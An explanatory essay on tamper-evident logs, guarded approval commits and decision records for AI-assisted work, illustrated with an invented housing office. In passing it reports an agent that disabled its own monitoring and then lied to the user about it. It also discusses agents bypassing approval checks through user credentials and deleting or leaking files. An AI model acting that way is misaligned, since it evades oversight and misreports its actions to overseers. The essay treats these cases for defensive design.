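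### Signatures and outside copies

A digital signature on each event stops anyone without the signing key from rewriting it undetected. If the official has one key and the case system another, the official can't forge the system's events. But whoever has a key can still sign a false event, and valid signatures on events 1 and 2 don't reveal that event 3 is missing.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a 1990s paper by Schneier and Kelsey, describes how to protect earlier log entries from an intruder by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine and a separate trusted machine start with the same secret key. After each entry, the logging machine hashes the key to get the next one and destroys the old one. Hashing can't be reversed, so an intruder who breaks in at noon gets the noon key but none of the earlier ones, and can't rewrite the morning's entries.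 If the intruder cuts off the last few entries and continues the log from there, the sequence of keys will have a gap. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check the log.

The paper acknowledges the method's limits. Nothing protects entries written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. Cryptography can't prevent deletions, and it can reveal them only if the logging machine eventually contacts the trusted one. The method also assumes an honest start, since an office that meant to falsify its own log could save the first key.

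A dishonest operator is harder to deal with. The remedy is to give somebody else the latest hash, which depends on every event before it. If the housing office sends that hash to the city's audit office every evening, any later change to the day's events will produce a different hash. The audit office can also detect if the log has been cut short, because the hash it holds will no longer appear there. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines write each other's latest hash into their own logs, so that a forger would have to alter several logs at once.

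Events recorded since the last copy can still be changed, so the interval between copies matters. An official who handles sixty files a day, with perhaps twenty events per file, produces about 1,200 events a day. Copying every hundred events instead of every evening reduces the work open to change from up to a day's worth to about forty minutes' worth.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several ways of placing a hash outside the operator's control. The second row below adds the arrangement with the audit office.

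| Method | Whom a later reader must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signed summary of the log | Whoever has the signing key | Negligible |
| Copy of the latest hash at another office | That office | Someone there must receive and keep it |
| Timestamping authority, a service that signs a hash together with the time | The authority | Low |
| Transparency log, a public log that accepts only additions | Whoever runs the log | Low |
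| Public blockchain | No single party, as long as the chain keeps running | Medium |

The researchers projected the blockchain's costs from measured usage and assumed prices. With one commitment per hundred events, 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. They rated the other methods by judgement, without building them for comparison. They recommend a public blockchain only when the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on anyone neutral to hold the hashes. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. A housing office already answers to an audit office and a tribunal, so it probably doesn't need a blockchain.

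*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log that an organisation runs itself may reveal tampering, but the reader still has to trust the organisation. The same is true of a timestamping service run by the office's own IT department.

These protections need little computing time or storage. In the tests of *Agent Flight Recorder*, recording an event with full protection took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each action against a policy before allowing it. At twenty events per file, the official above would generate about 300,000 events in a working year, or roughly 150 megabytes, excluding the documents themselves. The greater demand is on people's time, because somebody has to look after the signing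 keys and occasionally compare the hashes. If the audit office never checks the hashes it files, they will deter some people but won't reveal any tampering.

### Events that nobody recorded

All these methods protect only the entries a log contains. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm tells its clients that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log for March is hash-chained and signed, passes verification, and lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through, shows four such emails from the agent's account, one more than the log lists.

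The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log doesn't cover, or the log may have lost the entry. A person may also have sent it from the agent's account, and because that account is shared, the gateway's record can't show who sent it. Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of records on four levels, rising from unprotected to append-only, hash-chained and signed. The March log would get the top grade even though a quarter of the emails are missing from it.

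Zhao proposes that every organisation name a second writer for each kind of important action, a system outside the agent's control that keeps its own record. An auditor then compares this record with the agent's own. An entry found only in the second writer's record suggests that the agent left something out, and an entry found only in the agent's record may have been invented. In the housing office, the postal system could record every letter sent, and the document store could record every page opened. The comparison would reveal a refusal letter with no matching approval, or an approval from an official who never opened the file.

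A formal argument in the same paper shows that the firm's claim is easier to refute than to support. One email without an approval is enough to refute it, provided that the log of approvals is complete for the period. To support the claim, the firm needs independent records that would have shown any violation. If the agent's log is the only record, no analysis of it can distinguish a March without violations from one in which a single unapproved email was hidden. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore asks organisations to specify in advance which policy a claim refers to, which period it covers, which records would settle it and who writes them. Legal duties to keep logs don't replace these specifications, since Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging from high-risk systems without specifying which records would settle a given claim.

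In agent software, the record rarely has a second writer. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen frameworks for running AI agents, and in all of them the program that runs the agent was the only writer of the record. They made one such program produce 28 false records, half with a model reply left out and half with an invented sentence added. The program's own hash chain verified all 28, but a separate log kept outside the program exposed them all. A widely used program also dropped some of the model's requests from its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs, without any interference.

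Careful reading would not have been a good substitute for the outside log. When three human annotators judged each record by majority vote, they flagged 37% of altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered ones. An agent's own account can't replace an outside record either, because the agent may be wrong about what it did or misreport it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that an agent had removed its monitoring and then falsely told the user that it had not.

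An outside log roughly doubles the storage, at a minimum. The one that Dai and colleagues built needed 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and 2.78 times as much in the form they stored it. The part that monitored traffic between the program and the model could not capture the result of an agent's last action, because that result never went back to the model. An operator who runs the outside log can also rewrite it. As a further check, the researchers compared the log with the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched.

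### The bank's chatbot

The mortgage scenario from Ojewale and colleagues illustrates how far a good audit trail can take an investigator. A bank fine-tunes a language model on old customer-service transcripts and connects it to its product catalogue. It releases the chatbot to some customers, while human loan officers still make the final lending decisions. Months later, the bank's underwriters tell a customer who followed the chatbot's guidance that the recommended mortgage does not suit the customer's income and risk profile. A loan officer passes on the complaint, and the risk and compliance teams open a review.

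| What the reviewers ask | What the trail contains | What they must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Which version was running? | Release events for that date and group of customers | Nothing, if the events are complete |
| What instructions and settings did it have? | Configuration events | The text of the instructions, if the trail has only a label for it |
| Who authorised the release, and on what terms? | Approvals and waivers, with reasons and conditions | Whether the approvers understood the risk |
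| Did anyone make emergency changes? | Later configuration events and their approvals | Changes made outside the normal process |
| What did the chatbot tell the customer? | A hash of the reply, perhaps with a short preview | The full conversation, from a restricted log |
| Why was the advice unsuitable? | The order of changes before the conversation | An analysis of the logs, and interviews with staff |

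With a trail, the reviewers can answer the questions in the top rows in an afternoon or so, instead of spending their first weeks searching deployment tools and old email. They can then use the interviews for the questions that need them. The paper does not test this, and it lists studies of how auditors actually use such trails as future work.

The last row reflects the limit mentioned earlier, that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. Suppose engineers changed the chatbot's instructions on Monday and the customer received the bad advice on Tuesday. The change is a likely cause, but the old instructions might have led to the same advice. The bank could test this by putting the customer's question to both versions many times, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Even then, the bank would learn only about the model, not about why people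 made their decisions. If a manager extended the release to more customers despite a poor test result, the trail will contain the approval and whatever reason the manager typed in, but the bank will have to ask the manager whether that was the real reason.

### Keeping private material out of the trail

Logging the full text of every file would let auditors answer more questions, but it would also create a second copy of the applicants' bank statements and medical letters. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal material as possible, and favour data about an event over its text. In their library, the emitter in front of the running model records hashes of the request and the reply, the time taken and an optional preview that is redacted by default. Where the log needs some content, it can hold a redacted summary while the original stays in another system with stricter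 access.

A hash in the trail lets the office prove later that the doctor's letter it produces is the one the AI system received, but it can't bring back a letter the office has lost. A hash also hides short texts poorly. Anyone who knows that a hash covers a monthly income in whole pounds can hash every figure up to 10,000 and see which one matches. Mixing a secret random value into the text before hashing prevents this, but the office then has to keep the random value safe.

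Different organisations often hold different parts of the record. The company that supplied the summariser has the logs of how it trained the model, and won't want to hand them to a city council. The design handles this with signed pointers. The company publishes a signed reference to a particular event in its own log, plus a few harmless fields such as the model's version and a hash of the test report. The council's auditor can confirm that the event exists and that the test report matches the hash, without seeing the rest of the log. The auditor still depends on the company to produce the report when asked.

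Rules on deleting personal data can conflict with a log that nobody may change, because removing an old event breaks the chain. If the personal content is stored elsewhere and the trail holds only its hash, the office can delete the content on schedule and the chain still verifies. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt the content of each event under its own key. A tribunal investigating one rent grant then receives the keys for that grant's events and can read nothing else. Destroying keys can also serve as deletion, but the system derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so erasing one event's key has no effect while the batch key survives. Whether this kind of erasure satisfies European data protection law depends on the circumstances, and the researchers do not claim that it does.

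Officials have an interest in privacy too. A tribunal can use a log to check whether an official approved a refusal after only twenty seconds, but a manager can use the same log to monitor how long officials take for lunch. Ojewale and colleagues argue that logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, and that access to the logs should be recorded. Their design does not specify how long an office should keep a trail or who may read it.

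Scientists face a related problem when they use AI to write papers, since their drafts and reviews are often confidential. Journals increasingly ask authors to disclose such use, but no one can check a statement like "an LLM was used for language editing". *Inspectable AI for Science*, from April 2026, proposes that authors package their interactions with the model as a research object, a bundle of files with a machine-readable description of what each file is and how it relates to the others. Researchers already share data and code in this form.

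The bundle opens with an inspection card of about a page. It lists the model and its settings, a hash of the input material, the files available for inspection, what the authors used the model for, and how they checked its output. The bundle also contains the instructions given to the model, the authors' own reading notes, the model's drafts, a table that matches claims to sources, and a record of the authors' edits. Access is tiered, so a peer reviewer might see the settings and hashes, while a trusted auditor might also see redacted logs.

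The published example (the literature review mentioned earlier) replaces the full instructions and replies with hashes and removes the timestamps to keep the authors anonymous. That is reasonable for peer review, but without timestamps a reader can't tell whether the authors checked the draft before or after they submitted the paper. Readers also have to take the authors' word for the card's statement that they verified all claims and references. The edit record would be better evidence because it shows where the authors changed the draft, though an author who checked everything and found no mistakes would leave no edits.

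The proposal is a position paper with one demonstration and no study of whether reviewers find the bundles useful. It acknowledges that the paperwork could become burdensome without automation, and that authors who disclose AI use may be judged less competent. It also suggests leaving out exploratory conversations and keeping only those that materially influenced the result. This saves effort, but authors decide what counts as material, and they could easily omit an early conversation in which the model suggested their main argument.

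## Approval points that bind a decision to what was reviewed

The housing office's log entry for 10:31:20 reads "official approves the refusal". With a hash chain and an outside copy of the latest hash, a tribunal can be confident that nobody has altered the entry. But the entry doesn't show which draft the official approved, what was on the screen, or which version of the eligibility rules applied. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the same defect in a log that reads "Alice approved".

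*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) illustrates the consequences with an invented advertising agency. Six months into a campaign, the client's new marketing chief insists that the tagline is not the one the client approved. The agency has the email with the version it sent, and a reply, "looks great let's go", from a predecessor who has since left. Nobody can work out exactly what the new chief is objecting to.

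A log also can't prevent an unapproved change. Before AI agents, the person who approved a software change typically held the login that put it into effect. Now the agent may hold the login while a person reviews the change on another screen, so the agent can go ahead without approval.

### How a guarded commit works

*Guarded Commits* proposes a check just before a workflow does something it can't cleanly undo. In the housing office, that is sending the letter.

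1. When the workflow starts, a component called the transaction manager fixes the version of the policy that applies and the part of the append-only ledger that later checks may rely on.
2. A validator examines the plan, a map of the steps and the possible routes between them. Every route to the letter must pass through the right kind of approval.
3. The software assembles the evidence that the policy requires and shows it to the reviewer. It stores this evidence, along with the version of the program that displayed it.
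4. The reviewer approves, edits or rejects the draft. The ledger records the decision, the reviewer's identity and credentials, the time, the policy version, and hashes of the evidence and the draft.
5. A separate component, the commit adapter, compares this record with the action about to happen. It sends the letter only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What a failure might look like in the housing office |
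|---|---|
| The route taken includes an approval of the right type for that route | A file with medical evidence got only the approval meant for ordinary files |
| The decision rests on the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start | The official applied last year's income limit |
| The letter matches the hash in the decision | Someone changed the letter after the official approved it |
| Any reused or automated decision meets its own conditions | The software applied an old approval to a file with new evidence |

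If a condition fails, the adapter blocks the letter. A missing or invalid decision can go back to a person, while a problem with the route goes back to the validator. Delivery can still fail when the record is valid, because the mail system may be down. In that case, the adapter tries again with a code derived from the record, so a mail system that recognises the code won't send the letter twice.

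This design works only if the adapter alone holds the credential for the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials, so an agent could bypass the adapter. An organisation can prevent this by issuing short-lived credentials only to the adapter, or by blocking the agent's network access to the service. The design also assumes that whoever runs the ledger and the adapter is honest.

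The stored evidence shows the tribunal what was on the screen, but not whether the official read it. It also leaves out anything the official learned elsewhere, such as from a phone call with the applicant.

### When a draft changes after approval

Suppose the official approves the refusal, and the ledger records the letter's hash as 52d8. An AI step meant to simplify the wording then shortens the last paragraph and drops the deadline for appeals. The adapter computes the hash of the letter it is about to send and gets 9b1e. Because the hashes differ, the adapter blocks the letter, and the file goes back to the official, who can restore the deadline and approve the new text.

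If the official edits the draft while reviewing it, the ledger records separate hashes of the unedited draft, the edit and the edited draft. The software checks that applying the edit to the unedited draft produces the edited one, and the adapter will send only the edited draft. An auditor can then distinguish the official's changes from the AI system's wording.

Software developers already have a simpler version of this check. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the site records the changes a reviewer approved and can dismiss the approval as stale if they later differ, but only if the project has turned that option on. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, which gives security advice for open-source projects, recommends turning it on. Otherwise, a developer can get harmless code approved and add dangerous code just before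 merging.

In the advertising agency's case, *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* has the client sign an approval that contains the hash of the final artwork. If the agency had kept the file, it could then prove which tagline the client approved.

Correcting a comma changes the hash just as dropping a deadline does, so strict matching sends even trivial changes back to the reviewer. The office could limit the extra work by showing the reviewer only what has changed since the last approval.

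### When an old approval may count again

*Guarded Commits* allows software to reuse a person's earlier decision on an identical request if the policy version is the same, the contexts match, and the reviewer's credentials are still good enough. The software then writes a new record for the current request that points to the original decision. A reused decision can't be the source for another reuse, so an auditor never has to follow a chain of copies.

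The difficulty is deciding what counts as a match. For changes to code, the researchers required the same repository, policy version, automatic check results, and changes, after removing differences in formatting. In the housing office, matching on income alone would be dangerous, because two applicants with the same March income may have very different doctors' letters. Requiring the whole file to match would be safe, but such matches would be rare. Even then, reuse applies the first decision without anyone weighing the second case, which matters if the second applicant is entitled to a fresh review.

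*Beyond Object Validation* (2026) notes that people approve different things for different reasons. A specialist who confirms that the formulas in a report are right has not authorised anyone to send it. The paper therefore requires each approval to state the type of decision, the approver's role, the version and hash of the artefact, and the time. Nobody may use an approval for another artefact or risk unless a policy expressly allows it.

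Standing approvals, which let software repeat an action without asking each time, can also let unreviewed changes through. Suppose a manager allows the housing office's system to send reminder letters from an approved template that takes its deadline from a separate table. If someone changes the deadline in the table, the template's hash stays the same, so checking the hash won't reveal the change.

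In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) examined 5,251 changes in 20 public software repositories. Each repository had a file that someone might be asked to approve, such as a list of deployment steps, and that file led to others. Of the 542 changes that affected any of these files, 296 (about 55%) changed the other files but not the approved one. One repository accounted for 130 of them, and without it the share falls to about 44%. These were ordinary changes by developers, with no attacker involved.

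A standing approval tied to all the relevant files would have come up for renewal on those 542 changes, about one in ten. An approval tied only to the approved file would have come up for renewal on 246 of them and stayed in force without any alert on the other 296. Somebody also has to list the relevant files. When Hossen asked two coding agents to do it, their records covered the necessary files in 59 of 62 runs, but two records for a cloud deployment omitted all 42 files that configured it. The paper recommends treating an agent's list as a proposal and checking it against another source, such as the deployment tool's record of what it reads.

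Approvals can also expire. In *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which deals with AI agents that prepare material for shared data spaces, each approval covers one exact draft, can be used only once, and expires after a short time. *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed authorisations, rejects an agent's action if the authorisation has expired or if the software's list of withdrawn authorisations is too old to trust.

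Strict expiry can block an action everyone would have wanted, such as an emergency payment when the manager's authorisation expired the night before. *Mandato* lets the manager approve the blocked action afterwards. The log keeps the original refusal and adds the later approval as a new record, so nobody can present it as an approval given in time.

### Testing with synthetic plans and old decisions

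Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the validator on 999 artificial workflow plans with 333 different branching layouts. They added three kinds of fault: a missing approval, an approval of the wrong type, and an approval that covered only some of the routes. The validator rejected every faulty plan and accepted every sound one. This is good evidence that the algorithm works as its designers intended, but it is little evidence about security, because the researchers wrote the plans themselves and the test didn't include an agent trying to get around the adapter.

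They also replayed 271,035 records of past decisions from three public collections: 236,532 machine translations that volunteers had edited for Wikipedia, 33,056 code changes written by AI agents, and 1,447 records of people accepting, editing or rejecting writing suggestions. The software reproduced the recorded hash in all 252,386 cases where the collections included the finished artefact.

The researchers then used the replay to estimate how many human reviews the system could have skipped and how often its decision would have differed from the person's. They tried reuse alone, then reuse with rules that let some low-risk items through automatically. They had no such rule for writing suggestions.

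| | Code changes | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse alone: reviews skipped | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Reuse alone: decisions that differed, out of all cases | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Reuse and rules: reviews skipped | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Reuse and rules: decisions that differed, out of all cases | 0.1% | 10.6% | 27.6% |
| Reuse and rules: decisions that differed, out of skipped reviews | about 1% | about 42% | about 38% |

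For code, the rule let through changes that affected only documentation and seems to have done little harm. For translations, it let through short, low-risk passages that had passed checks on terminology and structure. Among the additional reviews this rule skipped, the human decision had differed from the automatic one about 63% of the time. Some editors had smoothed clumsy phrasing or moved phrases around, which the automatic checks couldn't detect. Because the ledger names the rule behind each automatic decision, the researchers could trace the extra disagreement to this rule.

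Disagreement may have been high for reused decisions because the test for matching translations compared the source text, the languages and the policy version, but not the machine's draft. The test for writing suggestions likewise left out the suggestion. A person could have approved one draft and sensibly rejected another with the same source. Two careful editors may also treat the same sentence differently, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either made an error.

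No reviewers used the system in these tests, and the researchers didn't compare it with a working approval process. The old records lacked proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the figures for reuse show only how often similar cases recurred. It is still unknown whether storing the evidence makes people review more carefully, or how much of their time the extra checks would take.

### Type C: authority without a guarantee of correctness

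In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) asks which decisions need a person at all, a question that guarded commits leave to policy. Tan's framework for safety-critical engineering divides a workflow into units and assigns each one a type. A unit is Type A if a reliable automatic check can decide whether to accept the AI system's work, and Type B if a statistically calibrated check can. Type D covers established software that does the job without AI, and Type E covers other work without AI.

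Type C is for work that needs human judgement. Its result may leave the workflow only through a recorded act by an identified, authorised person. In one version, AI writes a draft and the person accepts it, perhaps after changing it, as when an official signs an AI-drafted refusal. In the other, AI only advises and the person produces the result, as when an official reads an AI summary and then writes the letter.

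Both versions require the organisation to keep four things:

- the person's identity and authority to decide
- a record of the act itself
- the origin of every AI contribution
- the reasons for the decision and the evidence consulted

Until all four are in place, people must do the work without AI. A shared login called "housing team" would fail the first item, no matter how carefully the team read the files.

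Tan is explicit about how little this rule guarantees: "Human authority does not imply human correctness". The rule ensures that an authorised person released the result and that others can identify what AI contributed. It does not establish how often the result is right, or whether the person would have done better without AI. The paper derives conditions under which a process with an automatic check performs at least as well as the one it replaces, but it offers no such result for Type C. Nothing in the required records limits how often a person accepts a bad draft, and someone who rejects a draft and starts again may still be influenced by having seen it.

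The paper's case study shows the difference between authority and correctness. It analyses part of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing, in a workflow of 17 units, ten of them Type C. Before the analysis, Tan approved the rules for judging the stress results. One result was 246.5 megapascals, just over half the permitted 469. But a coarser version of the computer model had given 182.6. The two differed by 25.9% by the study's measure, and the rules allowed only 5%, so the software withheld a pass and referred the result for human judgement.

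The approved rules excluded the area around the clamped end of the spar, where Tan expected a local peak in stress. Outside that area, the highest stress was 246.5 megapascals, near the tip. The right person had approved the rules and the approval was properly recorded, but the rules made no provision for a result like this. Tan recorded the gap as a limitation and did not change the rules, because changing them after seeing the result would have defeated the purpose of approving them beforehand. The study had no independent reviewer.

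Tan also applied the framework to the records of an earlier run of the same analysis, from April 2026. None of the 22 items met the requirements for its type. Checks labelled as formal or statistical verification were, on the surviving evidence, unrecorded human judgements. An outsider therefore couldn't establish who had accepted what, or on what basis, though the engineering may still have been sound.

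A commit adapter could enforce much of the Type C rule by blocking any release without a decision from an authorised person. The office would have to turn off automatic approval rules for those decisions, because they allow approval without a person deciding. To have two officials approve every refusal, the office would also have to extend the design, which handles only one decision-maker at each approval point.

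### Approval in current practice

Many published workflows have no approval point. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform on which people connect AI models to email, databases and other services. They traced the routes from each model's output to actions in outside services. In 26.5% of the templates, the output could reach a service directly, and in 41.8% it first passed through automatic steps such as conditions or format checks. Only 167 templates (2.8%) had an explicit human approval step on any such route. In most of the rest, they found no route to an outside service.

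These figures describe designs, and the researchers didn't observe the workflows running. Public templates include many tutorials and demonstrations, and companies may add approval steps to their private versions. The researchers looked for explicit signs of approval, so they could have missed informal review, such as somebody reading saved drafts before sending them. But they counted a template as human-controlled if it had at least one approval step, even if other routes bypassed that step.

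In one of the templates with an approval step, an AI system improves a submitted text, and the workflow asks a person to approve it by email or on Slack, a messaging service. Approval leads to publication, and rejection leads to a separate process. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a manager. A housing office would need a similar rule for when an official is off sick, because if it treated silence as approval, it would send refusals that nobody had read.

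An approval request may not tell people enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 80 reports, a contributing cause was that users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command instead of its effects. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" permits whatever is in that script, which could include deleting files. The reports can't show how common such failures are, since people rarely post about approvals that went well.

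Researchers built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user has seen which files it added, changed or deleted. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the system prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, and interrupted the user less.

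A housing office could follow the same principle. An official who clicks a button marked "run decision step for case 4817" is approving a command. A better screen would show the letter as the applicant will receive it and state that approval will refuse the grant, close the file and start the time limit for an appeal. Showing the effects also means fewer prompts, because the official can approve the refusal once instead of approving each step that leads to it. Zhong and colleagues point out that people who face frequent prompts tend to approve them without looking.

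## Recording the reasons people gave

An approval record can prove that a named official approved the exact text of a letter while particular evidence was on the screen. To judge whether the official deliberated, a tribunal also needs to know which question the official thought was open, what the options were, the reasons for and against each, who disagreed, and what changed anyone's mind. Planners and software engineers have tried to record this information for more than fifty years, but have often given up because it took too much work. AI can now write it down in seconds, but the written reasons are then weaker evidence that a person thought of them.

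### Issues, positions and arguments

Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the issue-based information system, or IBIS, in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970). They meant it for planning and political decisions, where people disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. An IBIS divides a discussion into issues (questions), positions (possible answers), and arguments for or against those positions. An argument can raise a new issue, so the record grows into a network. In 1988 Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman described gIBIS, a program that drew this network on a screen and let several people add to it.

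Here is the decision about the rent grant in that form.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Issue 1 | When does the applicant's sick pay count as income? |
| Position 1a | In March, when it arrived |
| Supports 1a | The rules count income in the month it arrives |
| Objects to 1a | The payment covers three months, so March makes the applicant look better off than they are |
| Position 1b | Spread over the three months it covers |
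| Supports 1b | It reflects what the applicant had to live on |
| Objects to 1b | The rule on income has no exception for late payments |
| Issue 2, raised by the objection to 1b | Can the office waive the rule in cases of hardship? |

The refusal letter would contain only position 1a and the argument for it. In the table, a supervisor can also see that issue 2 has no positions under it, because nobody answered the question.

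The three elements alone don't show who chose position 1a or what persuaded them. The office would have to add a line such as "I first favoured 1b, then read the rule". It could also record what would overturn the decision. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, suggests checking whether an agent's result includes its "reversal condition". For the rent grant, this might be a letter from the employer showing that part of the March payment was a loan.

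Many software teams use a shorter form, the architecture decision record. Michael Nygard's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) proposed writing a page or two for each important decision, with a title, status, context, decision and consequences. A team that changes its mind writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded. Nygard's template has no separate section for rejected options, which is the section a reader most needs to tell whether the team deliberated. Some later templates add one.

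### Who writes and who benefits

Jonathan Grudin's *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (1988) argues that software for groups tends to fail if it makes extra work for people who don't benefit from it, which may explain why people abandon such records. The table above helps the applicant, a tribunal next year, and whoever inherits the official's job. The official doesn't benefit, and has to admit in writing that nobody answered issue 2. If each table takes ten minutes, an official who handles sixty files a day would need ten hours for the tables alone.

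IBIS also interrupts people's thinking, because they have to classify a doubt as an issue, a position or an argument before they have worked out what it is about.

People keep up records for longer when they use the records themselves. Conklin and Burgess-Yakemovic (1991) described a team at the computer maker NCR that kept a plain-text version of IBIS during a long project and found the notes useful. The same incentive probably explains some of the popularity of architecture decision records, since the developers who write them often have to maintain the software later. Housing officials have less of this incentive because they rarely see a closed file again.

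### Reasons written by a model

An AI system can fill in the table in seconds from the file and the official's rough notes, and the official needs only a minute or two to check it. It might also flag issue 2 as unanswered.

But suppose the official signs the draft refusal after twenty seconds, and the system then writes the rationale: "The officer considered spreading the sick pay over three months but concluded that the rules do not permit this." The rules do forbid it, but the official never considered it. A note like this used to be fairly good evidence of deliberation, because an official who hadn't thought about the sick pay would have had no reason to write it. Once a model can produce such a note for any file, a tribunal can infer very little from it.

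The usual reply is that people can correct a draft, and a corrected draft is better than an empty box. This has considerable merit, because the applicant at least gets reasons to contest, and the official may read "concluded that the rules do not permit this" and realise that nobody checked. Rivelli (2025) gives the reply some support in *AIMED*, a philosophical paper about using AI in ethical deliberation. Rivelli argues that a model's argument becomes a reason only when a person assesses it, adopts it and takes responsibility for it. An official could therefore adopt a reason without having thought of it first.

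The reply depends on people correcting the draft. A fluent rationale that nobody read can be worse than no record, because a tribunal that finds an empty box at least knows the reasons are missing. The rationale may also discourage correction. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which explanations alone failed to reduce overreliance on AI, and in some cases increased it by making people trust the system more.

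An office that accepts AI-written rationales should keep the model's draft alongside the corrected version and mark whether the model or the official contributed each argument. An argument that the official added from a phone call with the applicant is good evidence that the official thought about the case, since the model had no access to the call. A rationale without corrections is ambiguous, because the official may have considered the draft and agreed with it or may have approved it without much thought.

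### A test with nineteen conversations

*LLMography* (Bousmah, 2026) comes close to testing whether a record can show that people directed and corrected an AI system. It proposes keeping and scoring the conversation between a person and a language model. In the prototype, an OpenAI model reads the conversation and gives scores out of 100 for qualities such as human direction, auditability and the traceability of the final output. The model also assigns a label from A (minimal AI assistance) to E (insufficient traceability).

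Nineteen engineering students supplied conversations about project reports, diagrams and code. Scores for human direction averaged 86.8, and no student scored below 75. The average scores were 72.8 for auditability and 77.1 for traceability. Fourteen of the conversations got label C, "Human–AI co-produced".

Single-turn conversations are the most informative because the student has no chance to correct the model's reply. The table compares them with the longest conversation.

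| Task | Turns | Human direction | Auditability | Traceability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backend debugging specification | 1 | 95 | 90 | 90 | B: AI-assisted, human-directed |
| Technical design specification | 1 | 95 | 90 | 100 | A: minimal AI assistance |
| Procedural instruction guide | 1 | 100 | 10 | 0 | A: minimal AI assistance |
| Data science report | 106 | 88 | 72 | 80 | C: human–AI co-produced |

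A long, precise instruction shows what a student wanted, so high scores for direction may be fair. But a single turn can't show whether the student read, checked or changed the reply. Two of these single-turn conversations still scored 90 for auditability, well above the 106-turn conversation. The instruction guide scored 0 for traceability but did not receive the label for insufficient traceability.

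Bousmah acknowledges that nobody compared the scores with those of human judges, and that the method can't detect edits made outside the chat. Bousmah also used ChatGPT to prepare the paper, which gives that process scores of 94 for human direction and 90 for auditability. Readers would need the conversation to check those scores.

The study therefore doesn't show that people correct AI drafts well enough to make the reply succeed. It supports keeping conversations more than it supports scoring them. The scores have the same weakness as an AI-written rationale, because in both a model describes what a person did. A tribunal would learn more from an official's message saying "no, that payment covers three months" than from a score of 87 for human direction.

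### Who thinks first

An office can avoid some of these difficulties by having the official write a note before the AI system offers an answer, so the note can't be a paraphrase of that answer.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a prototype built this way. Experts use it to set the standards for judging how well AI systems answer questions. A "nugget" is one piece of information that a good answer should contain or avoid.

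1. An expert reads the systems' answers in random order, with the systems' names hidden, and highlights passages or writes notes. In the paper's example, about avocados, the note is "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity".
2. The expert marks each nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
3. A language model turns the note into a question with standard wording, which the expert can edit.
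4. The model shows which answers would match the question, with quotations and a grade from 1 to 5. If the wording catches too much or too little, the expert changes it before committing.
5. The model applies all the nuggets to all the answers, and the expert checks whether the resulting ranking makes sense.

The model may not propose nuggets of its own, so every criterion can be traced to a passage a person highlighted or a note a person wrote. Dietz wants to avoid two problems with the usual arrangements. People who review a model's proposals tend to agree with them, and people who score long answers without help get tired and let their standards drift.

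In the housing office, the official would read the file, highlight the doctor's letter and type "three months' pay at once, does it all count in March?" The AI system would then find the rule and draft the office's letter. A note timestamped before the draft is much better evidence of the official's own reasoning than a rationale written afterward, provided the official didn't get the note from another AI tool.

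However, experts using the prototype see AI output before they form their criteria, because the answers they highlight come from AI systems. If every system left out the same important fact, the expert might not notice. The paper demonstrates the tool but reports no user tests, so it's unclear whether experts produce better criteria this way or how long they take.

Rivelli reverses the order, using AI to explore possible rules and people to justify the choice. The method is meant for making rules, so suppose the city wants a new rule on late payments. A small group of experts states the principle the rule should serve, such as not penalising people for an employer's delay. A language model then drafts several competing rules, each as a set of explicit steps. A committee of different people, working without AI, chooses one, amends it or rejects them all. It records the whole discussion, its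 reasons and any dissent, with the names of those responsible. The city later monitors the effects and must revise the rule if they differ from what the committee expected.

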